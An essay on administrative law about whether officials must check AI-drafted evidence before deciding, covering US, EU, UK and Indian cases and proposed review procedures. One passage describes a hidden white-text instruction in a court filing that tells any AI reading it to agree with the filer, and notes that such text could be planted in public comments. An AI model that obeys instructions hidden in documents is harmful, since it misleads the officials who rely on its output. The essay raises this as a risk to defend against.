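The leading US rule on what an official must read before deciding comes from a dispute over livestock sales in Kansas City. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture cut the fees that agents at the city's stockyards could charge, citing "careful consideration of the entire record" in his order. The agents brought 50 lawsuits, alleging that the Secretary had read none of the evidence and knew only what his employees had told him. The Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument, but the Secretary signed the order.

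In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the plaintiffs claimed that the Secretary of Agriculture had issued a rate order without hearing or reading the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the order was invalid if this was true, because the statute required a "full hearing". Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." The Court also refused to take the Secretary's word for the procedure he had followed, since officials could then satisfy the statute just by saying they had complied. The same caution applies to a preamble which says that the agency carefully considered all the evidence, because an AI model will write that whether or not anyone did.

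An official could "hear" a case without reading every page. Assistants could make inquiries, an examiner could take testimony, and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it, but the official still had to "consider and appraise" the evidence behind the decision. An official with a file of 300 data points can therefore rely on a good staff memo instead of spending 90 hours opening the sources.

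It is less clear whether a memo written by a model would be enough. The Court assumed that the people preparing the evidence had studied it. If a model chooses and summarises the studies and nobody opens them, it is hard to say that anyone has appraised them. An agency could reply that the model is just a new way of sifting the evidence.

The 1936 rule is also narrow, because the Court was interpreting one statute, for a kind of proceeding it compared to a trial. Refusing a licence or imposing a penalty may resemble a trial, but writing a general rule for pipelines doesn't. For most rules, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 requires only "consideration of the relevant matter presented".

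### Why the duty is hard to enforce

When the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1938, the Secretary had testified that he dipped into the record, took the agents' briefs home and discussed the proposed findings with his staff. The Court accepted this as sufficient consideration. It still struck down the order because the government had never properly told the agents what it was claiming, so they couldn't answer.

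The Secretary then set fees for the disputed years in a new order, and the agents' lawyers questioned him at trial about how much of the record he had studied and why he had disregarded a memo from one of his officials. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he should never have had to answer. Judges don't have to explain under questioning how they reached a verdict, and the Court gave the Secretary the same protection. It also declined to test his findings in detail against 1,340 printed pages of record and thousands of pages of exhibits, because that would have shifted much of the decision from the Secretary to the courts.

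Officials therefore have a duty to consider the evidence, but challengers can rarely prove that they didn't. The main exception comes from *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), which allows officials to be questioned after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, after evidence from outside the original record helped show that the explanation was contrived.

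A citation to an invented study might help a challenger show bad faith, since nobody can have considered an article that doesn't exist. But the agency could say that someone was careless with a footnote, which isn't bad faith.

The protection has a sensible purpose. The government's lawyers warned in 1936 that agencies could be paralysed if anyone who disliked a decision could question the official about it. An agency head who signs hundreds of decisions a year would have little time for anything else.

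A prompt and its output are files, though, and a court can read them without questioning anyone. Agencies will probably argue that these files are deliberative documents, like a staff member's drafts. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) that privileged deliberative documents don't belong in the administrative record. If courts treat prompts the same way, a challenger may never learn that the drafter asked only for evidence in favour of the rule.

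### What judges examine instead

Judges mostly review the agency's written explanation to decide whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". The standard account of that test comes from a case about car safety.

In 1977 the Transportation Department required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, starting with the 1982 models. It expected airbags in 60% of cars and estimated that the two devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and owners could easily detach most of them permanently. The department's road-safety agency decided that the requirement would cost around $1 billion and might have minimal benefits, so it cancelled the requirement.

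In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (White, 1983), the Supreme Court found the agency's explanation inadequate. The agency could have required airbags if detachable belts were the problem, but it had not considered doing so. All nine justices agreed on this point.

According to White, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. A decision will normally fail if the agency:

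- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it
- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of view.

Several of the errors in AI-drafted files fit this list. Citing a source that contradicts the claim comes under the third item, and a serious omission may come under the second. The missing airbag option was easy to notice because the agency's own earlier rule had included it, but a judge would probably learn of the state regulator's inspection trial in the pipeline example only if someone had mentioned it in a public comment.

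A court can't supply a reason that the agency didn't give, although it will uphold an unclear decision if it can follow the agency's reasoning. The agency normally can't defend its decision with new evidence either. If it discovers during a lawsuit that a study it cited doesn't exist, it usually has to reopen the decision and can't just give the judge a real study. That gives the agency a good reason to check the study before relying on it.

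Scholars describe the strictness of this review differently. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, calls the 1983 version of the duty demanding. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, describes the standard as fairly deferential in practice, especially on technical questions. Invented sources are a partial exception to this deference, because a judge can recognise them without technical knowledge.

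The administrative record helps with some checks. A challenger can compare the footnotes with the record's index and ask about any cited study that is missing. If table 6 of the safety board's report is in the record and one of the parties points it out, the judge can read the correct leak rate there.

The record won't normally show whether anyone at the agency opened table 6, or which studies a search tool failed to return. It can even make the agency look more careful than it was. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, imagines a housing agency that uses AI to answer more comments than usual, and in more detail. The agency would seem very attentive to the public, though perhaps nobody there had read even the best comments in full.

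### Does one false citation sink a decision?

One false citation usually isn't enough for a court to overturn a decision. The APA requires courts to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", better known as harmless error, which means they disregard mistakes that made no difference. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), the Supreme Court said the person challenging the decision normally has to show that the error was harmful.

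This is close to asking whether the false data point was a decisive claim. Here is how it might apply to the pipeline rule, which costs $40 million a year:

| Error in the justification | Effect on the calculation | Likely view of a court |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date for the region's first pipeline | None | Harmless |
| Leak rate of 1.8 where table 6 gives 1.4 | Benefit falls from $54 million to $42 million | Arguable |
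| Leak rate of 1.8 where the latest edition gives 1.1 | Benefit falls to $33 million | Harmful, if the later edition was before the agency or a commenter raised it |

The middle row is difficult because the rule still passes, but its margin has shrunk from $14 million to $2 million. With so little to gain, the agency might have chosen a cheaper option. A judge who calls the error harmless is guessing what the agency would have done, which courts are supposed to avoid. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court acknowledged the tension between excusing harmless errors and avoiding such guesses, and sent the question back to the lower court.

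An agency can also protect itself by giving several independent reasons. The D.C. Circuit will uphold a decision on one sound reason if the agency would clearly have acted on that reason alone. This gives drafters a legal incentive to cite more support, since a false citation matters less when 20 others appear to back the same conclusion.

The ruling on the teen-pregnancy grant notices doesn't show how much a single false citation matters, because most of the notices' citations were bad and the policy had other legal faults. According to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), the judge found that the government had not given enough evidence for its policy. He might have ruled the same way if HHS had cited nothing.

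Proving a serious error doesn't always undo its effects. Courts can send a decision back for a better explanation and leave it in force in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit decides whether to do so by weighing how serious the fault is against the disruption that cancelling the decision would cause. In the grants case, K-12 Dive reports, the judge did not order HHS to reinstate the cancelled grants, because of doubts about the court's jurisdiction.

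### Can an agency rely on a model it can't explain?

Arvind Salem, writing in The Regulatory Review, argues that the opacity of AI models is itself a legal problem. An agency may not rely on factors that Congress ruled out, but nobody can tell exactly which factors influenced a model's output. If an improper factor influenced the output, an agency that followed it also relied on that factor. The risk is greater with commercial models, because suppliers train them on material such as social media posts and often keep the details secret.

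One objection is that human minds are opaque too. An EPA official may privately consider costs when setting an air standard, although the law forbids it, so courts review procedures and written reasons. Salem replies that courts tolerate this opacity in people because they have no alternative, whereas agencies can choose not to use AI. Civil servants also swear an oath, and the law protects them if they report wrongdoing. This reply is strongest against fully automated decisions, because an analyst who checks and signs the model's work is still bound by the oath and covered by the protections.

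In The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, Cary Coglianese takes nearly the opposite view of specialised tools. He says it is almost certainly lawful for an agency to rely on a well-trained AI tool it has validated, even for help with policy. He adds that deliberately refusing to use a tool shown to outperform people would almost certainly be arbitrary.

But validation requires repeated tasks with known answers. An agency can test a tool on thousands of past benefit claims and compare its results with those of human officials. It can't do this for a question such as where to set the national ozone standard, because EPA basically sets one standard per pollutant. Coglianese found that ChatGPT would confidently recommend lowering the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion. EPA could not lawfully adopt that limit just because ChatGPT recommended it. It would still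 have to review the health evidence, compare alternatives and explain its choice.

*Machine Rulemaking* shows why neither position works for every case. In one of its hypothetical examples, a model flags securities lenders as likely rule-breakers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission confirms the pattern with its own enforcement data. The commission can justify its new rule without mentioning the model, so the usual legal test applies.

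In another example, a model predicts that drugs with a certain combination of features will harm children. The Food and Drug Administration can't explain the prediction or confirm it from historical data, but the model did well in earlier tests, so the agency requires extra testing of those drugs. The note concludes that the agency could probably satisfy a court with information about how it designed, trained and tested the model. The testing requirement might still be wrong, because careful design doesn't guarantee a sensible output. Amazon, for example, spent four years on a model for ranking job applicants and dropped it after the model learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

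Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, find a workable standard in older cases about mathematical models. Agencies that relied on such models had to explain their assumptions and methods, and defend any part that someone challenged. By analogy, an agency that relies on a language model would have to explain why it chose the model, how it prompted it and checked the results, and why it considers the results reliable. They quote the D.C. Circuit's statement that responsibility for a policy decision stays "with the agency rather than the computer".

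The same court has warned that officials may breach their duty to consider comments if they rely on "severely skewed" staff summaries. Ascher and Lewis think the warning could apply to a model's summary, although they admit the rule's limits are unclear. They also cite a 2025 proposal by the Department of Government Efficiency to have a person spend 12 minutes reviewing each AI-written plan to repeal a regulation. At the rates in the 90-hour budget, 12 minutes is enough for the existence and support checks on one data point.

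The dispute about opacity matters less when a justification is built from cited facts, because a reviewer can open table 6 and read the number without knowing how the model found it. The commission's securities rule was acceptable for the same reason. Opacity remains a problem for what the model left out, since the reviewer can't tell whether it never found the later edition, found it but didn't use it, or classified it as irrelevant.

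None of these arguments amounts to a rule that officials must check every source. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher says staff must always carefully check the citations in a model's output, but he does not suggest that courts could enforce his principles as rules of procedure.

### Instructions from the White House

Federal agencies must also follow memorandum M-25-21 from OMB, the president's budget office. Issued in April 2025, it replaced the Biden administration's guidance and sets minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies must test a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision should be able to appeal to a human where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and must stop using noncompliant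 high-impact systems unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. Some limited pilots are exempt.

These practices apply to the system and its operators, so an agency can comply without checking the facts in any particular document. They also cover only high-impact uses, which may not include using a tool to supply all 300 data points for a decision made by a person.

OMB's guidelines under the Information Quality Act of 2000 do cover the facts themselves. Under these guidelines, agencies review the quality of information before they publish it. For influential scientific and statistical information, the guidelines call for enough transparency that qualified outsiders could reproduce the results. People affected by an error can ask the agency to correct it. An invented study would fall short of these standards.

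The act is hard to enforce. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that it gives nobody a legal right to accurate information. A pipeline company can ask the agency to correct the leak rate, but if the agency refuses, the company would probably need a different legal claim to sue.

### Europe: explanations people can understand

EU data protection law gives people more specific rights when a computer makes a decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result.

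The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to give it to the regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

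The suggestion about different data is similar to the thresholds in the water authority's claim table, which the farmer can use to identify which measurements to dispute. A complete 90-page printout of the hydrological model could still be useless to the farmer.

However, the ruling covers only decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing of their personal data. It wouldn't apply to a pipeline rule, or to a decision made by an official who truly reviews the evidence. An official's signature alone may not be enough to take a decision outside the ruling. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision when the lender relied heavily on it.

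Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance, is the only use for which Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a result separately before anyone acts on it.

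High-risk uses include helping authorities decide on public benefits and examine asylum claims, though the Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for these uses. Even then, a tool that drafts the evidence section of a general regulation would mostly fall outside the list of high-risk uses.

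### Britain: reasonable inquiries

Britain has no statute like the APA that sets out general grounds for reviewing decisions, but its judges have developed similar tests. Jenner & Block's *Government Pressure on Regulators Could Prompt Premature AI Adoption* predicts that most challenges to AI-assisted decisions will allege irrationality or unfair procedure. A decision based on a hallucination might be irrational. A regulator that can't explain its decision may be unable to show that it considered the relevant factors. Jenner & Block is a law firm, so its forecast of more litigation also promotes its services, but the grounds it describes are well established.

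An older case, *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1977), comes closer to a duty to verify. The House of Lords held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer the question properly. The official decides how much inquiry is enough, and judges intervene only if no reasonable official could have been satisfied with so little. Opening the sources for the few decisive claims seems a reasonable step, but a judge would be much less likely to expect it for all 300 data points.

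British ministers can rely on their civil servants, as the Secretary of Agriculture could. But in a 2005 case about herbal remedies, the Court of Appeal held that a minister doesn't automatically know everything their officials know. If officials leave a crucial fact out of the briefing, the minister has not considered it. Similarly, a caseworker who reads only an AI summary could fail to consider the central event of an asylum claim if the summary omits it.

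Courts can also correct some factual mistakes. In *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that the mistake must concern an existing, objectively verifiable fact and must have played a material, though not necessarily decisive, part in the reasoning. The person challenging the decision must not have been responsible for the mistake. If an official relied on an invented study, that mistake should often meet the verification requirement.

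Britain has its own version of the harmless error rule. Since 2015 the High Court has had to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would have been much the same without the fault, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting one. A regulator's decision could therefore stand despite a few invented citations if plenty of sound evidence supported it, as it could in the United States.

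### A tax order in Mumbai

In October 2025 the Bombay High Court cancelled a tax assessment of the company KMG Wires because it cited three non-existent court decisions. KMG Wires had reported income of about ₹31 million for the year, and the tax officer had raised this to about ₹279 million. The judges said that officials with court-like functions must not rely blindly on AI results and should cross-check them before using them.

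That is about as direct a statement of the duty as a court has made, but the assessment had other faults besides the invented cases. The officer had disallowed the cost of certain purchases, saying the supplier hadn't answered an inquiry, when it had replied with invoices and other documents. The company also had no proper chance to respond to another large addition to its income. Any of these faults might have been enough to reopen the assessment.

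The court sent the case back and told the tax officer to give the company a new notice, a hearing, and advance warning of any court decisions the officer planned to cite. The advance warning takes little work, and it lets the company look up the citations while the officer can still change the order. This procedure suits a tax case because one taxpayer with a lot to lose can check a few citations. It would be harder for a family living beside a pipeline to check 300 data points.

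### Before the signature and after the lawsuit

Lawyers now have a more explicit duty to check AI-assisted work than the officials they represent do. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that a US federal appeals court now requires human review of every court filing that uses AI. A government lawyer defending the pipeline rule there would have to arrange a human review of an AI-assisted brief, but the officials who used AI to write the rule's 200-page preamble would have no equivalent duty under *Morgan*, *State Farm* or the APA.

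Before signing, a US official must consider the evidence and give reasons that follow from it. The guidance on information quality also requires agencies to review facts before publication, but it lets each agency decide how, and outsiders have little power to enforce this. The rules on high-impact AI require tests and training for some systems. An official can meet all the specific procedural requirements without opening any given source, as long as staff have done something that counts as review.

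The threat of a lawsuit does more to encourage checking, but it works unevenly. Someone affected by the decision has to find the error, have grounds to sue, and show that the error mattered. Even then, they may not get their grant or licence back. If someone has lost a benefit of a few hundred dollars a month, hiring a person to check the evidence may cost more than the benefit is worth.

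## Which procedures and tools would make AI-supplied evidence checkable?

The law rarely requires officials to open a source before they sign a decision, so scholars, lawyers and some regulators have devised their own procedures. Some test the evidence in each decision, while others test the AI system and then rely on it for many decisions.

### A dossier on each AI system

Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, wants agencies to compile a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system they rely on to make rules or decide individual cases. It would join the administrative record, so challengers could use it in court. Among other things, the agency would document:

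- what the system does, and whether a person reviews every output, only some or none
- where its data came from
- how often it makes mistakes, and whether it makes more of them for some groups of people
- what happened when testers tried to make it fail
- each change to the system and the reason for it
- who at the agency is responsible, and what the supplier keeps secret.

For example, a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic may do badly on claims involving long COVID. Someone whose claim failed could use the dossier to find out whether the agency had tested for this. The dossier is less useful for checking a single fact. A reviewer of the pipeline rule might learn from it that the drafting tool misreads 2% of tables, but not that it misread table 6.

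Suppliers also update their models, and a new version might lead to more refused claims even if the regulations stay the same. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger" to deal with this. Agencies could make minor updates freely, but if an update substantially changed the outcomes, the factors behind them or the effect on different groups, the agency would have to revise the dossier, announce the change and explain the expected effects.

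An agency could apply the trigger by running 1,000 past cases through both versions. If the old version approved 600 and the new one 540, the agency would compare the drop with a limit it had set in advance. It should also compare the cases one by one, because a new version could refuse 100 people the old one approved, approve 100 the old one refused, and still have the same approval rate.

In return for this work, courts would presume that the technical parts of an agency's decision were reasonable if an independent auditor confirmed that the agency had tested, documented and monitored its system properly. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed. Caputo calls this "deference to audit" and suggests that agencies' own audit units, inspectors general and GAO could share the auditing. He admits that internal auditors may have the same blind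 spots as their colleagues and that the outside bodies would need more technical staff.

The main danger is that a court might extend the presumption from the tool to the facts. Even if an audit correctly finds that a tool cites its sources accurately 98% of the time, the leak rate could be in the other 2%. Besides the audit, Caputo wants someone to check the citations in AI-written explanations against the record.

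### A list of what the search left out

Niu has a proposal for finding omissions. When a model with a search tool drafts a decision, the system would save an "evidence bundle" with three lists:

- the material that went into the model's input
- the documents that the search found but the ranking step dropped
- the passages that the system cut because the input was full.

Each excluded item would have a standard reason code, such as redundancy or wrong jurisdiction. The bundle would also record the query and the version of the document collection.

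Suppose a search for leak rates on old pipelines returns 40 documents, and the model receives ten. A reviewer scanning the other 30 titles might find that the safety board's latest edition was coded "redundant" because its title is almost the same as the 2016 report's. This check could take a couple of minutes and wouldn't require understanding how the model works. An auditor with bundles from many decisions could also test whether the system tends to drop a particular kind of evidence, such as studies by state regulators.

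The bundle can't list what the search never found. If the state regulator described its inspection trial as an "accelerated integrity assessment", the query might not return it. A draft that took 100 searches, each with 30 exclusions, would also leave 3,000 titles to scan, which would take more than four hours at five seconds each. A drafter could also run several searches and keep only the bundle with the most convenient results, so the system should save every query automatically.

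Niu also wants to make it harder to approve a polished draft without thinking. Before signing a high-stakes decision, an official would have to inspect the sources, ask for more evidence or record a reason for approving it. Each draft would come with a critique, and the official would record how they had resolved the disagreement. The critique would help an official who has seen only one side of the argument. But if the model that wrote the draft also writes the critique, it may raise only a few weak objections.

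### Tasks that agencies shouldn't give to a model

Ascher and Lewis want agencies to explain their choice of model, their prompts and how they checked the output. This explanation would help a reviewer spot a leading question. They also argue that administrative law requires people to participate substantively in rulemaking, and call this "a floor, not a ceiling". The Department of Government Efficiency's plan for cutting regulations allowed 0.01 seconds of review per public comment. At that speed, a person would review the 700,000 comments on the fine-particle standard in under two hours.

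That plan is an easy case. Ascher and Lewis leave open how the standards apply when staff do more than rubber-stamp the output, and most disputes will probably involve such cases. They expect lawsuits, regulations and perhaps new legislation to settle that question.

Ascher would also rule out some uses. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) concludes from the humanities grants case that agencies should use language models only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully review the output. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* is stricter, excluding any task for which verifying the output would take about as much effort as doing the work.

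Summaries of public comments are a borderline case, because a full check may require reading every comment. The same essay suggests two tests that take less work. An agency could have the model summarise the comments on an old rule and compare the result with what its staff wrote at the time. For a new rule, staff could select a sample of comments they consider significant and check whether the summary covers them.

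Ascher's limit requires an agency to estimate, before it starts, how much work verification will take, and an agency keen to use a model will probably underestimate. But the limit does give drafters a reason to make their work easy to check. For example, a use that fails with output in a long paragraph might pass if the output were a table with locators.

### What a reviewer can see, verify and approve

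Many agencies simply promise "human review". Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, argues that this phrase covers at least three different safeguards. Hopkins has worked in British policing and investigations, and takes his examples from court cases:

| Safeguard | How it failed or was needed | What a regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can see everything that influences the AI | A litigant in Connecticut hid white text on a white background, telling any AI that read the filing to agree with him | Extract the file's text and compare it with the visible page |
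| The reviewer can verify the content | AI-generated transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, although she had not made them | Contact the supposed author and find a second source |
| The approval applies to the version people use | A Florida lawyer said he had removed invented authorities from a draft, but the uncorrected version still reached the court | Attach the approval to one version and block any other |

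The hidden text had no effect because the Connecticut court wasn't using AI. An agency that summarises comments with a model would be more vulnerable, since a company could hide an instruction in a 500-page submission.

In the transcript case, the opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies, which they could not have found by reading the false transcript more carefully. Similarly, an official cannot find such discrepancies by checking an AI summary only for signs that something is wrong.

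Software can keep approvals attached to particular claims. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026) proposes giving each claim a status, linked evidence and an owner. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) also proposes recording which model version drafted an argument and who approved or changed it. A reviewer could then quickly find out who had approved the leak rate of 1.8, but the record wouldn't show whether that person had opened table 6 before approving it.

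*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that appointing competent reviewers isn't enough if the wrong outputs reach them. If software sends reviewers only the claims it marks as low-confidence, nobody will check the ones it gets wrong with high confidence. Checking a random sample of the remaining claims would at least show how common those errors are.

### Making the submitter prove it

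Regulators also receive AI-written evidence from the companies they regulate, and some now require the submitter to check it. The Ontario Energy Board's *Adoption of Amendments to the Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025) requires parties, as of 1 December 2025, to disclose any filed content that they generated with AI for the proceeding. The board's suggested statement confirms that a named party or representative verified the content without using generative AI. A similar disclosure applies to letters of comment from the public, and the board expects one for documents its own staff file.

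Irish courts have a comparable rule. According to Irish Legal News' *High Court practice direction imposes verification requirement on use of generative AI*, since September 2026 everyone involved in civil proceedings in the High Court must make sure that AI-generated material has been independently checked, and a check by another AI tool doesn't count.

A proposed US rule of evidence would require anyone relying on machine-generated evidence to show that the evidence rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system applied those methods reliably to the facts (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*, 2025). The public could comment on the proposal until 16 February 2026.

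These rules make sense because the submitter usually has the sources. A pipeline company can check a figure from its own maintenance records in minutes, while the regulator might need days to obtain them. However, submitters can easily write false statements, and someone who used AI carelessly may not disclose using it. The regulator still has to check a sample and reject filings that fail. It should probably be more lenient with a family writing a letter than with a company that employs lawyers.

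The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission has rules for both outsiders and its own staff. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, anyone who signs a filing affirms a good-faith belief that its facts are true. Its *Policy on Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in force since September 2025, requires staff who use AI on a case to keep it in a "closed container". For example, they can load only the documents filed in that case into NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents. Staff must read the cited sources themselves, and the lead analyst must read every comment. If the use of AI could distort the record, their briefing paper must disclose that use and explain how they checked the result.

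This procedure is good for a small case because the reviewer already has every document the model could legitimately cite, so finding the source is easy. But the container also excludes anything that nobody filed, such as another state's inspection trial, unless an analyst looks for it separately. Reading every comment is realistic for 200 comments but not for 700,000. The policy also includes model disclosure statements in which staff say they "personally verified" the content, and a busy analyst could paste one in without checking anything.

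### Check the decision or certify the system?

Checking the evidence in every decision takes a lot of time, and certifying the AI tool spreads the work over all the decisions it is used for. Suppose testing a tool takes 2,000 hours. Over 50,000 benefit claims, the testing comes to 2.4 minutes per claim, compared with nine hours to check a file of 30 data points by hand. An agency that uses the tool to write one pipeline rule would need all 2,000 hours for a single decision.

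A certificate also describes average performance, so nobody can tell from it which data points in a particular file are wrong. If a tool gets 99% of data points right, a file of 300 will contain about three errors. If the errors are independent, there is a 5% chance that the whole file is correct and an 18% chance that at least one of 20 decisive claims is wrong.

Small error rates add up in the same way when a decision has several steps. Canale tested three models on 300 invented company projects, each of which needed a series of reviews on matters such as security and contracts. The models completed 74% to 95% of the individual reviews correctly, but got every review right for only 25% to 77% of the projects. An agency should therefore certify the whole process, not just each step. A conventional program with fixed rules completed all 1,700 reviews correctly, but it received the rules and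 facts in a form it could use directly, whereas in most government files establishing the facts is the hard part.

There is also a legal argument for keeping evidence about each case. *When AI Makes the Record Unprovable*, published by Pascal, summarizes a paper by Daniel Verloop on Dutch administrative law. ChatGPT wrote the summary, so a lawyer should read Verloop's paper before relying on the summary. According to the summary, a general assessment of a system can't show a court what the search returned in one person's case, which settings applied or what the official copied into the file. Running the search again doesn't solve this, because the documents and the model may have changed. Agencies would need contracts that let them export logs of these details, and would have to keep the logs until the time for appeals had passed.

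Certification is also limited because certifiers can't test every question a user might ask. In the humanities grants case, the error was in Justin Fox's vague question.

Certification can replace a check of each case when the cases are alike, the agency has plenty of past cases with known answers, and it can easily correct a mistake. The agency must also be using the version it tested. Calculating whether someone's income is below a benefit limit meets these conditions, as long as people can appeal and staff check a random sample of cases. Confirming that a cited article exists in a journal's index also meets them.

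Certifying a tool can't replace checking its evidence when the decision is one of a kind and a single fact could reverse it. For example, there is no set of past pipeline rules with known correct answers to test a tool on. An agency can still use certified software for the routine parts of such a decision and have its reviewers check the rest.

### A 40-hour review of 300 data points

In one design for the pipeline file, the drafters submit saved copies of the sources and a claim table that includes locators and marks the 20 decisive claims. Software then checks all 300 citations against library and journal databases. Any citation it can't match goes back to the drafters, who must produce the source or delete the claim. The reviewer's 40 hours start only after the drafters have dealt with these citations.

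| Task | Items | Time per item | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence checks, by software | 300 | – | 0 |
| Full check of the decisive claims | 20 | 1 hour | 20 |
| Support checks on a random sample of the rest | 54 of 280 | 10 minutes | 9 |
| Search for omitted evidence | – | – | 8 |
| Recording the results | – | – | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **40** |

Reviewers should look for omissions first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Someone reviewing the pipeline rule could first list the evidence a good justification would include, such as results from states that have already tried five-year inspections. They could then email all 50 state regulators, search the literature, and compare what they find with the public comments and the list of documents the drafting tool excluded.

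With an hour for each decisive claim, a reviewer can check the cited source and look beyond it. For the leak rate, they would notice within minutes that table 6 had been misread, then have time to find the later edition and see from the agency's spreadsheet that the rule loses money. People who know the subjects should check the 20 claims, so an engineer might take the leak rate and an economist the cost of damage.

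The reviewer draws the random sample after the drafters have submitted the file, and returns the file if two or more of the 54 data points are bad. The review would work well for some errors and badly for others:

| Error in the file | Would the review catch it? |
|---|---|
| An invented study | Almost certainly, if the software compares every part of the citation and the drafters have to produce a copy |
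| A misread or outdated figure in a decisive claim | Probably |
| 22 serious errors among the 280 other data points, about the rate in medical journals | Yes: the sample has a 95% chance of including at least two |
| One wrong figure among the 280 | Probably not: a 19% chance |
| A decisive claim that the drafters marked as background | Probably not, unless the reviewer notices its effect on the calculation |
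| The state regulator's inspection trial | Probably, if the regulator answers the email |
| An unpublished trial by a foreign pipeline company | Almost certainly not |

The percentages assume that the reviewer recognises every error they encounter. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one of the 22 serious errors falls from over 99% to about 90%, and the chance of finding two falls further. Even a perfect reviewer who finds no errors in the sample can conclude only that probably fewer than 14 of the 280 are wrong. The reviewer should therefore use the three hours of recording to tell the signing official honestly: "We confirmed that all the sources exist, but did not read the sources for 226 of the 300 data points."

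One person doing five hours of careful work a day would finish in eight working days instead of the 18 needed for the 90-hour check. The cost falls from $9,000 to $4,000. The review pays for itself within a year if it has a 1 in 1,750 chance of stopping a mistake that would cost the public $7 million a year.

Officials still have little reason to do this review voluntarily. The official who expected an average of 10 hours of trouble from signing an unchecked file would save 30 hours by skipping it. An agency would have to make the review compulsory, for example by refusing to publish a rule without the reviewer's record.

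### Will it become a ritual?

Any compulsory procedure can turn into a form that people fill in without thinking. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) tested what a program can detect from a record of a decision. The program checked whether invented records had the required structure. Of 164 versions with one defect each, it rejected every version with a missing required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, limits and route for appeal were all empty. More thorough programs would catch some of these defects, but Brandes notes that a false record can pass every automated check.

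Legal duties to give reasons have the same problem. Online platforms in the EU must explain why they remove or restrict content. Brandes examined 25 of these statements, and in 18 of them the platform didn't explain in its own text why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the first round of coding, which Brandes checked. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners. Most of those who noticed a change from keeping records for accountability called it positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them.

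The best protection is to test the reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting errors and measuring how many of them reviewers catch without help. If a manager adds five errors to the sample of 54, a reviewer who normally catches half has a 3% chance of missing all five, so one who misses all five probably isn't reading the sources. Caputo suggests looking for officials who never overrule the AI, or who approve its recommendations faster than anyone could read them. But a low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, since the tool may rarely be wrong.

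Niu accepts that these safeguards slow decisions but thinks the delay is justified. In Ontario, companies complained that the disclosure rule was unnecessary because applicants already had to attest to the accuracy of some filings. The Ontario Energy Board replied that those attestations didn't cover all filings or all parties, but it narrowed the rule to generative AI and to documents written for the proceeding.

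Much of the delay from checking comes from work that the agency should have counted from the start. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but produces a draft that takes an experienced colleague fifteen minutes to check. The tool may still be worthwhile, but the agency should know who is doing the extra work. Skipping the checks can also cause delays later. According to SEJ, former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions in which agencies used AI. In an emergency, four specialists could check the 20 decisive claims in one day and leave the rest of the review until after the decision, provided the agency can still reverse it.

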